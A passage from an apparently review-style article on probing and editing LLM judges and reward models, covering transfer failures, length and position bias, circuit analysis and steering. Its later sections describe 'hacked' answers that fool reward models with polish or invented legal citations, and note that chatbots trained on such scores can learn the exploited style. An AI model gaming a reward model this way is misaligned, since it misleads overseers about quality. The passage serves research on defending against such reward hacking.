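The probes also failed to transfer between benchmarks. A probe trained on *LLMBar* and applied to RewardBench 2 lost 0.29 in accuracy. If that loss is relative to the verdict, as in the paper's other transfer tests, the probe's accuracy was below 0.4. Random errors would leave it near 0.5, so the probe must have learned a cue that predicts the worse answer on RewardBench 2. A preference for short answers would have this effect if the better answers there are usually longer. When probes were trained with one benchmark left out and then tested on it, they beat the verdict in only one of eight cases, although one version trained on pooled datasets gained 0.03.

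Labels can help fine-tuned models as well as probes. In a smaller comparison, Mukherjee and Sitaram gave 256 human labels per benchmark to a probe and to LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by adding a small set of weights. On LLMBar, accuracy rose from 0.437 for the verdict to 0.774 for the probe and 0.881 for LoRA. On JudgeBench, the labels helped neither method, and both scored 0.537, slightly below the verdict's 0.547.

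### Scoring one answer at a time

Mukherjee and Sitaram predicted that the advantage would disappear when judges score a single answer against a rubric, because there would be no second answer to differ in length or position. They tested this on 80 scores from each of Samiksha and Pariksha, two collections of human-scored answers in Indian languages. The table gives the average rank correlation with the human scores.

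| Collection | Judges | Stated score | Best layer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samiksha | 50 | −0.006 | −0.005 | 0.017 |
| Pariksha | 44 | 0.013 | 0.003 | −0.053 |

As predicted, the probe has no advantage over the stated scores, but the stated scores are also unrelated to the human scores. The same result would have appeared if the judges understood the languages poorly, the human scores were unreliable, or 80 examples were too few to train a probe. A more useful test would use a rubric on which the stated scores agree reasonably well with the human scores, so that a probe has a baseline to improve on.

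Scoring one answer at a time doesn't remove length as a cue. Examiners grade essays separately, and their grades still rise with word count. A probe could also learn that longer answers get higher scores, even if it processes each answer separately.

The null result seems to conflict with LAGER, Lai and colleagues' method of combining scores from all layers, which improved agreement with human ratings of single answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram list four differences between the settings: pairs or single answers, adversarial or ordinary examples, a trained probe or an untrained combination of layers, and the quantity each method reads. The first two don't explain the conflict, because the rubric tests also used single answers and ordinary examples. Their broader explanation is that hidden states help whenever the error enters at the output stage, which would include both judges misled by length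 and judges that assign badly calibrated probabilities to the possible ratings.

This explanation could be right, but testing it requires a measure of output-stage error that doesn't depend on whether a probe helped. The surface-confound score was supposed to provide one, but it doesn't cover LAGER. A simpler explanation is that the scores from LAGER's judges may have already agreed somewhat with people's, whereas the scores from the judges in the rubric tests did not.

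### Training small models on the probes' labels

If a probe labels preferences better than the judge does, its labels should be better training data. Mukherjee and Sitaram made three sets of labels for pairs of answers, using a judge's verdict, the lens probe and the original human preference. They then trained small language models on each set with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The table shows how often the trained models chose the human-preferred answer in new pairs from the same benchmark.

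| Benchmark and judge | Size of trained model | Verdict labels | Probe labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMBar*, Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5 billion | 0.463 | 0.787 | 0.825 |
| *LLMBar*, Qwen2.5-7B | 3 billion | 0.625 | 0.775 | 0.863 |
| RewardBench 2, Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5 billion | 0.906 | 0.931 | 0.960 |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma-2-9B | 1.5 billion | 0.940 | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| RewardBench 2, Qwen2.5-7B | 3 billion | 0.923 | 0.934 | 0.963 |

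Probe labels gave the better result in four cases. The researchers count the last row as a tie because a repeat run showed no difference. In the first row, which had 80 test pairs, probe labels closed about 90 percent of the gap between verdict labels and human labels.

The experiment doesn't include a model trained to prefer the shorter answer. On *LLMBar*, that rule agrees with people in 80 percent of pairs, so a small model that learned it perfectly would do about as well as the models trained on probe labels, which scored 0.787 and 0.775. On RewardBench 2, even the models trained on human labels, which scored 0.960 to 0.963, did no better than a classifier that sees only length. The experiment shows that the probe's labels are useful on the benchmark that supplied the probe's training examples, but not that the small models learned to recognize better answers, because a model that had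 learned to favor shorter ones could get about the same scores.

### A different target: whether an answer will be correct

Other researchers have applied similar tests to properties that are easier to define than quality. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tests if a probe can predict, before a model answers, whether the answer will be correct. The model, Ouro-RLTT, runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. In each short logic puzzle, it used a few facts and rules, such as "If the engine starts, then it is raining", to classify a statement as true, false or unknown.

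The probe's input was the hidden state averaged over the puzzle and the first 48 tokens of reasoning. The test used only answers in which a detector found no stated conclusion by that point.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of the 48 tokens | 0.515 |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.641 |
| Probe | 0.758 |
| DeBERTa, an encoder fine-tuned on the same text | 0.770 |

TF-IDF counts the words in a text and gives more weight to those that few other texts contain. The hidden states seem to hold information that is hard to get from the text if they are compared only with the first two baselines, but DeBERTa's result suggests that the word counts were a weak baseline. However, DeBERTa's result is unstable. It fell to 0.523, while the probe reached 0.777, when the study labelled each answer by the model's first conclusion instead of its last.

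Puzzle difficulty is another possible shortcut. The study tested this with 1,164 new puzzles and a baseline that combined the log-probabilities with six facts about each puzzle, such as the number of steps in its proof. This baseline reached an AUC of 0.681, and the hidden states alone reached 0.683. Together they reached 0.734. The increase of 0.053 over the baseline has a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so it could be zero.

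Comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same puzzle controls for difficulty. The probe gave the correct answer the higher score in 74 percent of 73 such pairs, compared with 52 percent for the baseline. But TF-IDF, which uses only word counts, did about as well, at 75 percent. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76 percent of the time when the wrong answer reached its conclusion first and 52 percent otherwise. It may have detected signs that the model was about to answer too soon. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the probe was right in 53 percent of pairs, which is consistent with guessing.

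### A different target: what a request requires

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes on ordinary texts and tested them on misleading ones. Most of the *LLMBar* results did not come from this design. Before the model replied, the probes predicted whether a user's request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything in the world, as booking a flight does.

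In one misleading request, the user says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many cables the report lists. The title makes it seem that the model should check a live inventory, but the answer is already in the request. GPT-5 wrote such requests, and Claude Sonnet 5 checked them without seeing the proposed labels. The researchers kept 220 and used none for training. Unlike Zeng and colleagues, they didn't select examples that a judge had got wrong.

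The probes and three text baselines were trained on the same 1,600 ordinary requests. The table shows how often each got all three labels right. Random guessing would get all three right 12.5 percent of the time.

| Predictor | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Word and character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| E5 sentence vectors | 84.1% | 37.3% |
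| Probes on four models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |

Testing the probes on misleading wording reveals two effects that a test on ordinary requests would have missed. The probes lose about a third of their accuracy, so surface cues must account for part of their success on ordinary requests. But their lead over the best baseline grows from 7–9 percentage points to 20–24, which is hard to explain if they use only the same cues as the baselines.

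On misleading requests aimed at one label at a time, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B was right 73 percent of the time about outside information, 67 percent about processing and 97 percent about changes to the world. The last figure calls for caution because the labelling rules decide that label from the literal verb. "Find a hotel" counts as changing nothing, even if the user plans to book one. The probe was therefore much more reliable when the wording determines the label than when the label depends on the request as a whole.

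Choo and colleagues also gave the models four examples and asked them to classify the ordinary requests in words. The models got all three labels right 54 to 69 percent of the time, well below the probes' accuracy. But the probes were trained on 1,600 labelled examples, so part of the gap may come from their additional training on the labelling scheme.

### A different target: the truth of a statement

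In the tests so far, surface cues could push a probe towards the wrong label. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) instead made true and false statements equally unusual in style, so that style couldn't reveal the label, and measured how well a probe could still separate them.

They added typos or stray punctuation, changed the word order to resemble the speech of Yoda from *Star Wars*, translated the statements into French and Spanish, or negated them and reversed the labels. To estimate how unfamiliar the result was to a model, they calculated its perplexity:

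PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gives each token after the ones before it. If a model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. For OLMo, a model with public training data, perplexity closely followed how often a statement's word sequences appeared in that data.

Earlier studies trained truth probes on plain statements and found that the probes failed on other topics or on negated statements. Such a failure may come from the probe. Haller and colleagues trained and tested their probes on text altered in the same way, so that each probe could adapt to the new style. They fitted more than 2,000 probes to ten models.

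Probes on Llama 3.1 8B began with an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. Both linear and nonlinear probes performed worse as perplexity rose. Performance also fell on three harder collections, most steeply on MMLU, a set of exam questions. It fell even on the MMLU questions that the model answered correctly in their original form, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the decline. Larger Llama models were no more robust and may have been less so.

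Haller and colleagues found that truth is harder to read from a model's hidden states when a statement's wording is unfamiliar. They conclude that representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to training text. Because they changed the true and false statements in the same ways, their results don't show that the models treat familiar statements as true.

Some of the decline may also come from damage to the statements. A typo in a city's name can make it unclear which city is meant, and automatic translation or negation can change a statement's meaning and leave it with the wrong label. Having people check that each altered statement has the intended meaning would give a cleaner estimate of the effect of style alone.

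Even with that reservation, the finding is a problem for quality probes that depend on factual accuracy. The model's hidden states separate true from false less clearly when the writing is unusual, so such a probe might catch a false claim in a polished encyclopedia article but miss the same claim in a language learner's essay.

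## Intervention experiments on models acting as judges

A probe only reads a judge's hidden states. Intervention experiments edit them while the judge is running and measure whether the verdict changes.

### Three edits to one judgment

Suppose a judge compares the two Everest replies, with the plain, true one as answer A and the formatted, false one as answer B. Its hidden state just before the verdict has only two numbers, which record how much more correct and how much more formatted A is than B. For this pair the state is (1, −1). The later layers use only the second number, choosing A if it is positive and B if it is negative, so the judge chooses B. A probe on the first number would pick the more correct answer in this pair and every other.

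| Edit | Hidden state | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −1) | B |
| Patching: copy the state from a run with the replies in the opposite order | (−1, 1) | A |
| Ablation: set correctness to zero | (0, −1) | B |
| Ablation: set formatting to zero | (1, 0) | Tie |
| Steering: add 2 to correctness | (3, −1) | B |
| Steering: add 2 × (0.8, 0.6) | (2.6, 0.2) | A |

The patch changes the verdict, but it replaces the correctness and formatting values together, so it shows where the deciding information is but not which of the two it is. Ablating correctness has no effect because no later layer uses it. Ablating formatting stops the judge from preferring the false reply but leaves it with no preference between the two replies.

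The last edit is the most misleading. A probe trained on ordinary pairs, where better answers also tend to be better formatted, might learn the direction (0.8, 0.6). Steering along that direction makes the judge choose the true reply, but only because the edit also raises the formatting number. The change could be mistaken for evidence that the judge has started to use quality.

### Where in the model the verdict forms

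Mukherjee and Sitaram made all three kinds of edit in 41 of their 50 judges. For patching, they ran the judge on each pair of answers in both orders. They then copied the hidden state from one run into the other, at the position where the judge outputs its verdict. They tried ten depths in each judge, using 8 to 12 pairs, and recorded the earliest depth at which the patch changed the verdict for more than half the pairs.

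In the median judge, patching took effect 0.58 of the way through the layers. Applying the model's final step to each layer's hidden state didn't reveal the verdict until about 0.91. Patching took effect before the verdict became readable in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements. A middle layer can therefore hold information that settles the verdict and that later layers can use, even though the final step can't yet read it. Part of this delay arises because the final step is adapted to the last layer's output. A trained probe may read the same information earlier.

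With ten depths and so few pairs, 0.58 is only approximate. The patch also covers only one token position, so the judge could have compared the answers earlier, at other tokens, before attention brought the result to that position. If a judge outputs the same letter in both orders, even a patch at the last layer can't change its verdict, so the method is of little use for studying pairs that the judge decides by position.

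The effect of a given amount of steering on the verdict grew with layer depth, from 0.13 at 20 percent of the way through the model to 0.47 at 50 percent and 1.70 at 90 percent. Later edits have fewer layers after them that could weaken or correct them, so this trend doesn't mean that the judge computes its verdict in the late layers.

Across judges, the earliest layer at which a patch could change the verdict was almost uncorrelated (0.06) with how much a probe improved on the judge's accuracy. The layer at which a verdict forms thus does not reliably predict how much information about human preferences a probe can recover.

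### Removing position and length bias

To find the source of position bias, Mukherjee and Sitaram ranked attention heads by their effect on it and ablated the highest-ranked ones. This reduced the bias by 33 to 54 percent, while ablating random heads reduced it by about 3 percent. Ablating heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51 percent on others. These heads produce part of the bias, but about half of it remains and must come from other parts of the model.

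Researchers found a direction in each judge's hidden states that tracks answer length, and removed that direction. Their measure of length bias went from 0.41 to −0.11, which suggests that the judges then slightly preferred shorter answers. Agreement with human labels stayed the same.

Removing the length signal did not raise the judges' agreement with people. Agreement should have risen if the judges had weighed quality but often given length more weight, because quality would then have decided more of the verdicts. Removing a style signal was therefore not enough to make the verdicts depend mainly on quality. The judges behaved more like the one in the worked example, which had no preference left once its formatting signal was removed.

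Another possible explanation is that, with length removed, the judges relied on a different surface cue, such as tone. Most judges score below chance on the adversarial *LLMBar* pairs, so a judge that lost its misleading preference and guessed at random would improve towards 50 percent. No improvement on such pairs would mean that some other cue still favoured the worse answers. On benchmarks where longer answers are usually better, the edit could lower accuracy on some pairs and raise it on others, leaving the overall score unchanged. The result is evidence against the idea that length was masking a strong quality signal, but it doesn't show that quality has no effect on the judgments.

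### Why attribution scores can mislead

Ablating every component of a large model is slow, so researchers often estimate each one's importance from a single run. One such method, direct logit attribution, calculates how much a component's output adds directly to the score of the verdict token. In the 41 judges, these estimates had a correlation of only 0.31 with the effect of ablating the components. Attribution was highest around layer 30, but ablation had the largest effect around layer 18.

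Most of the difference comes from indirect effects. For example, a head in layer 10 might record that the first answer is longer, and a feedforward block in layer 18 might turn that into a preference. The head would get a low attribution score because it adds almost nothing directly to the verdict token, but removing it would eliminate the preference. Mukherjee and Sitaram estimate that 82 percent of the biased effect reaches the verdict indirectly, more of it through feedforward blocks than through attention.

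They also report that their earlier calculation for reward models gave a correlation of about 0.97 between attribution and causal effect. A check with random heads showed that this was an artifact, and the corrected correlation was 0.32.

### The Latent Evaluator

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce its ratings, rather than starting from known biases. They wanted to know why a model's judgment can depend on how the question is asked. For example, Gemma-3-12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

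The experiments tested five models on five tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), how similar two sentences are (STS-B), how positive a Yelp review is, and how helpful a chatbot's answer is (RewardBench). Only the grammar and helpfulness tasks concern the quality of a text; a five-star review, for example, may be badly written.

For each task they paired texts with opposite labels, such as a good and a bad answer, and asked for a rating from 1 to 5. Both prompts in a pair had the same number of tokens, so length can't explain the difference in rating. They then estimated how much each connection between two components contributed to that difference:

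score = m · (S₁ − S₂) · ∇R

S₁ and S₂ are the first component's outputs when the model reads each text. ∇R describes how the model's probability-weighted average rating would respond to a small change in the second component's input. The factor m is 1 or −1, depending on which text gets the higher rating, so that contributions from different pairs don't cancel.

Because these scores are also estimates, the researchers checked them by patching. They ran the model on one text of each pair, set the highest-scoring connections to their values for the other text, and measured how much of the rating difference this recovered. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, patching 200 or fewer connections recovered nearly all of the difference, while patching random connections recovered almost none.

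They repeated the search with the same texts and a question that called for a category, such as yes or no, instead of a rating. The Latent Evaluator is the set of connections that appeared in both searches. The rest form branches they call Task Formatters, which turn a judgment into a particular kind of answer. For grammar in Gemma-3-12B, three attention heads served both formats, nine served only ratings and five served only yes-or-no answers. The overlap between different tasks was concentrated in the middle and later layers. The three shared grammar heads are in the last three of the model's 48 layers.

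### Judgment and knowledge

A part of the model that every task uses might be essential for everything, not just for judging. To test this, Feldhus and colleagues zeroed the output of the Latent Evaluator's components and asked the models factual questions. The table shows accuracy on MMLU's clinical knowledge questions, where guessing gives about 25 percent.

| Model | Components removed | Intact | Without Latent Evaluator | Without random components |
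|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 head, 9 feedforward blocks | 78% | 48% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 feedforward blocks | 76% | 47% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 heads, 4 feedforward blocks | 79% | 18% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 feedforward blocks | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 feedforward blocks | 79% | 82% | 80% |

The researchers conclude that four of the models have a separate system for judgment, the Latent Evaluator, because removing it damaged knowledge no more than removing random components did. But in the two smallest models, removing it lowered knowledge scores by about 30 points. The random sets matched the Latent Evaluator in the number and type of components but not in depth, so they could include early blocks on which all later processing depends. The random results were also unstable, with a standard deviation of 31 points over three trials for Qwen2.5-14B.

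Judging collapsed when the researchers disrupted the Latent Evaluator's connections one after another. They replaced each connection's signal with its value for a contrasting text, which is a different edit from setting whole components to zero. A better comparison would measure judging and knowledge after the same edit, with random components from the same layers as a control.

Gemma-3-12B is the exception. Removing only its three shared heads lowered accuracy on three MMLU subjects by 14 to 18 points, while removing three random heads had no effect. Its Latent Evaluator also overlapped heavily with the connections the model uses to recall facts, and 200 connections recovered almost none of the difference in ratings for RewardBench and Yelp. Feldhus and colleagues describe judgment and knowledge as entangled in this model. That may be an advantage when judging some kinds of quality, such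 as factual accuracy.

### One direction for a good rating

Next, the researchers tested whether the Latent Evaluator encodes judgment along a single direction. They subtracted the average activation for low-rated texts from the average for high-rated texts at each of its components, then added twice this difference while the model rated texts for another task. The table shows the average rating out of 5 before and after steering.

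| Model | Rating whether one sentence follows from another, steered with grammar ratings | Rating similarity, steered with yes-or-no answers about similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.75 → 4.94 | 2.86 → 2.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.32 → 4.98 | 3.04 → 3.47 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.27 → 4.21 | 3.40 → 2.74 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.87 → 4.96 | 2.94 → 3.01 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.36 → 4.94 | 3.71 → 3.70 |

A direction derived from grammar ratings raised logic ratings in all five models. Feldhus and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared representation of judgment, and attribute the failure in the table's last column to the Task Formatters. A simpler explanation fits the table equally well. The grammar direction might encode "give a high number", which would raise ratings on any scale from 1 to 5. A direction derived from yes-or-no answers would then encode "say yes" and have little effect on a numerical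 rating, even when both questions are about similarity.

Another experiment is evidence against the simpler account, at least in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers copied the Latent Evaluator's activations from a prompt that led to a rating of 5 into a yes-or-no prompt that would normally lead to "No". Qwen2.5-7B's answer changed to the positive label in at least 99 percent of cases on four of the five tasks, and the model never answered "5", so those activations must encode more than a particular number. But the transfer changed more than half of the answers in only 7 of the 24 combinations of model and task. On RewardBench, it succeeded in 5 to 41 percent of cases in models other than Qwen2.5-7B.

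The researchers attribute these failures to selective formatters, which work only when the judgment is in a suitable form. They acknowledge that the Latent Evaluator's activations may themselves depend on the format in those cases. The transfer test can't refute the theory if successes count as evidence for a shared evaluation and failures are always attributed to the formatters. The evidence that the judgment doesn't depend on the output format is strong for Qwen2.5-7B and much weaker for the other models.

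They also used training to find a single dimension of one head that carries the rating, and compared its value with human labels. On RewardBench, the correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.54 across models. This was higher than the correlation for the model's most likely rating in four of the five models, by at most 0.02, but higher than that for the probability-weighted rating in only one. The dimension therefore adds little information about helpfulness beyond what the output probabilities contain. None of these tests separates helpfulness from tone or formatting, which could still differ between answers of equal length.

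### Bias directions in seven judges

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the presentation of an answer and looked for the resulting change in the judge's hidden states. They took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, collected answers from six models, and had seven judges score them from 1 to 10. Then they added positive and negative versions of seven cues:

- a claimed author, such as "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:"
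- a note about what earlier reviewers thought
- a claim about how carefully someone had revised the answer
- the author's social group
- markers about citations
- slightly more wordy phrasing
- a change of tone

The first four interventions leave the answer unchanged. One of them, the byline test, separates the source hypothesis from the style hypothesis. Llama-3.1-8B gave unlabeled answers an average score of 5.84. The average fell to 5.46 with the label "GPT-2:" and was 5.85 with "GPT-4:". Since the text was identical, its style can't explain the drop. This judge uses information about an answer's source, though the effect here is small and only lowers scores.

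Negative cues lowered the average score in all seven judges, by 0.36 points in GPT-4.1 and up to 0.94 in Qwen3-14B. The strongest cue, a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average to 4.28. Some of this drop may be reasonable, because other people's opinions are evidence about an answer. But a note that 92 percent of reviewers had found the answer helpful also lowered the average, to 5.38.

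Xu and colleagues studied hidden states in three open models and reported steering results for Llama-3.1-8B. For each type of cue, they estimated a direction from the hidden states before and after the cue, using answers whose scores had changed by at least 2 points. Adding this direction while the judge reads an unaltered answer should lower the answer's score. The table shows the average absolute difference, in points, between the two sets of scores.

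| Negative cue | Cue added to the text | Steering with its own direction | Steering with another cue's direction | Steering with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' opinions | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author's social group | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Citation markers | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Claim about revision | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

A random direction of the same length had much less effect, so disturbing the model in general doesn't explain the result. Another cue's direction had about 40 to 45 percent of the effect. Xu and colleagues interpret this to mean that the cues share a bias subspace, with a separate part for each type of cue.

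The part that the negative directions share might have nothing to do with bias. All of these directions were estimated from answers whose scores had fallen, so they could all contain a component that represents a low score. One test would be to estimate another direction from answers whose scores fell for a good reason, such as a factual error. If that direction worked equally well as a substitute, the shared part would represent low scores in general. If it didn't, the judge would have separate representations of bad answers and unpopular ones, which would be directly relevant to whether judges distinguish quality from presentation.

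For three cues, subtracting a direction removed 52 to 62 percent of the bias in scores, or 45 to 54 percent on answers that the researchers hadn't used to estimate the direction. Having a language model rewrite the answer in neutral terms removed only 9 to 15 percent. About half of the bias remained after subtracting the direction, so the direction doesn't account for all of it.

The directions also helped predict which answers would lose at least one point. On three benchmarks outside the training data, the predictor reached an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read the text but had no training on these cues. But reviewers' opinions lowered scores far more than tone did, so a predictor that only recognized the type of cue could also do well.

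### Side effects of strong edits

Many of these edits probably push hidden states outside the range that ordinary text produces. In the study of seven biases, steering moved the scores about twice as far as the cue did. Xu and colleagues treat this as a sign of effective control, but a shift the same size as the cue's would be more convincing as an explanation of everyday bias.

Xu and colleagues limited the steering strength so that at least 93 percent of outputs were still valid scores. They note, however, that the order of the scores broke down before the outputs became invalid, so checking for valid scores isn't enough. After steering with the direction for reviewers' opinions, the rank correlation between the new scores and the original ones was only 0.58, compared with at least 0.95 for random directions. Some of the loss may come from ties at the bottom of the scale, since the average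 score started below 6 and the scores moved by more than 3 points.

The steering experiments on the Latent Evaluator had a similar side effect. Steering Qwen2.5-7B with grammar ratings reduced the standard deviation of its ratings from 1.53 to 0.05. The steered model gave almost every text nearly 5 out of 5, whether or not the statement followed from the other sentence.

Random edits can also do damage. In Gemma-3-12B, the steering vectors raised the average similarity rating from 3.44 to 4.61, while random directions of the same size lowered it to about 2. A drop in ratings can therefore reflect general damage, so an increase is more convincing evidence that an edit worked as intended, as when Karvonen's edits made a chess model win more games.

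Even a clear result shows only that a direction can control the output. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and don't claim that judges normally reach biased scores through the directions they found. Ablation can also miss a signal that the model stores in several places, which may have happened when Maiya and colleagues removed their preference direction.

### Testing whether judges use the preference signal

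Mukherjee and Sitaram leave open whether judges use the preference information that probes recover from them. Testing this would require an edit that is smaller than copying a whole hidden state and that keeps activations within the range ordinary text produces.

A researcher could start with two versions of the same comparison that differ only in quality. In the Everest example, the plain reply would say "70" in one version and "100" in the other, with the same competing answer. The probe would come from other pairs, in which neither length nor formatting predicts the better answer. The researcher would then run the judge on the "70" version, but replace the part of its hidden state along the probe's direction with the value from the "100" version, and leave everything else alone. The share of the judge's response that passes through this direction is

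share = (M_patched − M_70) / (M_100 − M_70)

where M is the judge's preference for the plain reply, measured before it becomes a verdict. Suppose M is 1.0 for "70" and −0.5 for "100". If the patch lowers it to 0.7, the share is −0.3 / −1.5, or 20 percent. The calculation works only for pairs in which changing the text changes M.

In the reverse patch, which is just as important, the judge would read the "100" version while the researcher held the probe's direction at its value for "70". If M still fell to −0.5, the judge would be getting the same information another way. The researcher would have to repeat the test with every direction from which a new probe could recover the label, and at every token after the changed number, because attention can copy the information again from earlier tokens. Patching directions that vary just as much but don't predict quality would show how much any edit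 of this size changes M.

The result would be most useful if reported separately for pairs where the judge's verdict was right and pairs where style misled it. If the share were near zero in both, the probe would be detecting a by-product that the judge doesn't use. A large share in both would mean that the judge uses the signal but style outweighs it when the verdict is wrong. If the share were large only for correct verdicts, misleading style would be stopping the signal from reaching the output, and removing that style should make the judge more accurate.

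## Studies of reward models and their sparse features

In its last step, a reward model computes an answer's score as a weighted sum of the numbers in one hidden state. Researchers can therefore calculate exactly how much a direction, such as one for polished style, raises or lowers the score. Developers train chatbots to get high scores from reward models, so if a reward model gives higher scores for polished style, the chatbots can learn to write that way.

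### From preferences to a score

To build a reward model, developers usually take a trained language model and replace its final step, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with a reward head. The head is a vector w with one weight for each number in the hidden state. For a prompt x and an answer y, the score is

r(x, y) = w·h(x, y)

where h is the last token's hidden state after the last layer. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the answer that people preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for paired comparisons, converts the gap between two scores into a probability that people prefer the first answer. Training minimizes the average of

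L = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where y₁ is the preferred answer, y₂ is the rejected one, and σ again turns a number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing.

The reward head has the same form as a linear probe, but training usually adjusts the layers below it too. The hidden states therefore adapt to people's preferences, including any preference for style.

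If a change of style moves the hidden state by v, the score changes by

w·v = |w| |v| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Style has no effect if v is at right angles to w. In the two-number version of the Everest example, the plain, true reply is (1, 0) and the formatted, false one is (0, 1). A head with weights (0.8, 0.6) scores the true reply higher, while one with weights (0.6, 0.8) scores the false reply higher. Suppose that in every training pair the preferred answer is both correct and formatted, and the rejected one is neither. Both heads then give the preferred answer a lead of 1.4, so the loss is the same and training has no reason to choose one over the other.

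### Crossing errors with styles

RM-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, contains comparisons that can distinguish two such heads. Each prompt has a correct answer and an answer with an error, and both come in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold. Pairing every correct version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons at three levels of difficulty.

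| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Correct, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Correct, detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A model that always chose the more elaborate answer would get every easy comparison right and every hard one wrong. If it guessed on the normal ones, it would score 50 percent overall. A model that responded only to content would do equally well at all three difficulty levels.

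*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports results on the hard level of RM-Bench for eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. The models averaged 56 percent overall but 30 percent on chat prompts, where seven of the eight scored between 17 and 33 percent. These chat scores are far below chance, like reward models' scores on expert-annotated creative writing. Style is the likely cause, because RM-Bench varies it separately from the error. Some of the models' choices may still be defensible, since a reader could find a detailed answer with one small error more useful than a terse correct one.

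The best recent results come from *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-8B to list the differences between two answers and label each one material or immaterial. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the user asked for them. The model then turns the material differences into criteria and judges both answers by them. During reinforcement learning, it earned a reward only if it chose the right answer, and the reward was larger when its reasons matched reference evidence from a larger model. It scored 76.1 percent on RM-Bench, compared with 72.5 for a 2024 version of GPT-4o and 67.7 for the best scalar reward model in the comparison.

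Chen and colleagues describe this as the best performance to date, but they left out the newer Skywork-V2 reward models. One of these, with only 3 billion parameters, scored 69 percent on the hard comparisons alone in Liu and colleagues' test. An overall score also includes the easy comparisons, where a preference for style helps.

### Editing the reward head

Liu and colleagues tried to remove the misleading preferences directly from the reward head. They built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a "hacked" one that may get a high score it doesn't deserve. For 784 pairs, lawyers drafted or revised good answers to legal questions, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each to add a single flaw while keeping its length and structure. The flaws include invented court cases, missing parts of a legal test and the removal of caveats such as "likely". The hacked answers are 1 percent longer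 on average. The other 419 pairs come from *LLMBar*.

For each reward model, the researchers chose the three or four kinds of legal flaw that misled it most often in the training pairs. They took the pairs in which the model had scored the hacked answer higher, subtracted the good answer's final hidden state from the hacked answer's, and averaged the differences. After rescaling to length 1, this average is the hacking direction for that kind of flaw. They then edited the reward head:

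w′ = w − αPw

P projects w onto the space spanned by the hacking directions, and α sets the strength of the edit. Setting α = 1 has the same effect as erasing those directions from every hidden state before scoring it.

The table averages the paper's results for the eight models. Each figure is the share of pairs in which the model scored the better answer higher.

| Test | Original head | Edited head |
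|---|---|---|
| Kinds of flaw used for the edit | 62.3% | 86.2% |
| All other kinds of flaw | 79.9% | 80.9% |
| *LLMBar* pairs in which the worse answer is off topic | 66.8% | 72.5% |
| *LLMBar* pairs in which polish hides a flaw | 79.8% | 78.7% |
| RM-Bench, hard level | 56.4% | 61.7% |
| RM-Bench, hard level, chat only | 29.6% | 46.2% |

The average gains given in the paper's text, 21.1 points for the targeted flaws and 2.4 for RM-Bench, are smaller than those in its table of results. The text also states that accuracy on the other flaws improved in every model, but it fell in three. Still, the edit clearly works on the flaws it targets, whereas fine-tuning on the same legal pairs, mixed with general preference data, raised accuracy on those flaws to only about 70 percent.

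Every edited head penalizes the hacking directions, so the gains don't show that the edited models ignore style and respond to substance. Along a hacking direction v, the edited head's response is (1 − α)(w·v), which reverses the sign of w·v because the researchers chose values of α between 1.10 and 2.50. In RM-Mistral, where α is 2.50, a change along one of these directions that used to add 1 point to the score now subtracts 1.5.

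A penalty helps when the hacked answer is always worse, as in this benchmark, and on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the more elaborate answer is always wrong. The harm would show up on the easy comparisons, where the more elaborate answer is correct, but Liu and colleagues tested only the hard level. They also considered RM-Bench results when choosing α, so that benchmark isn't a fully independent test.

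### How much of a hacking direction is style

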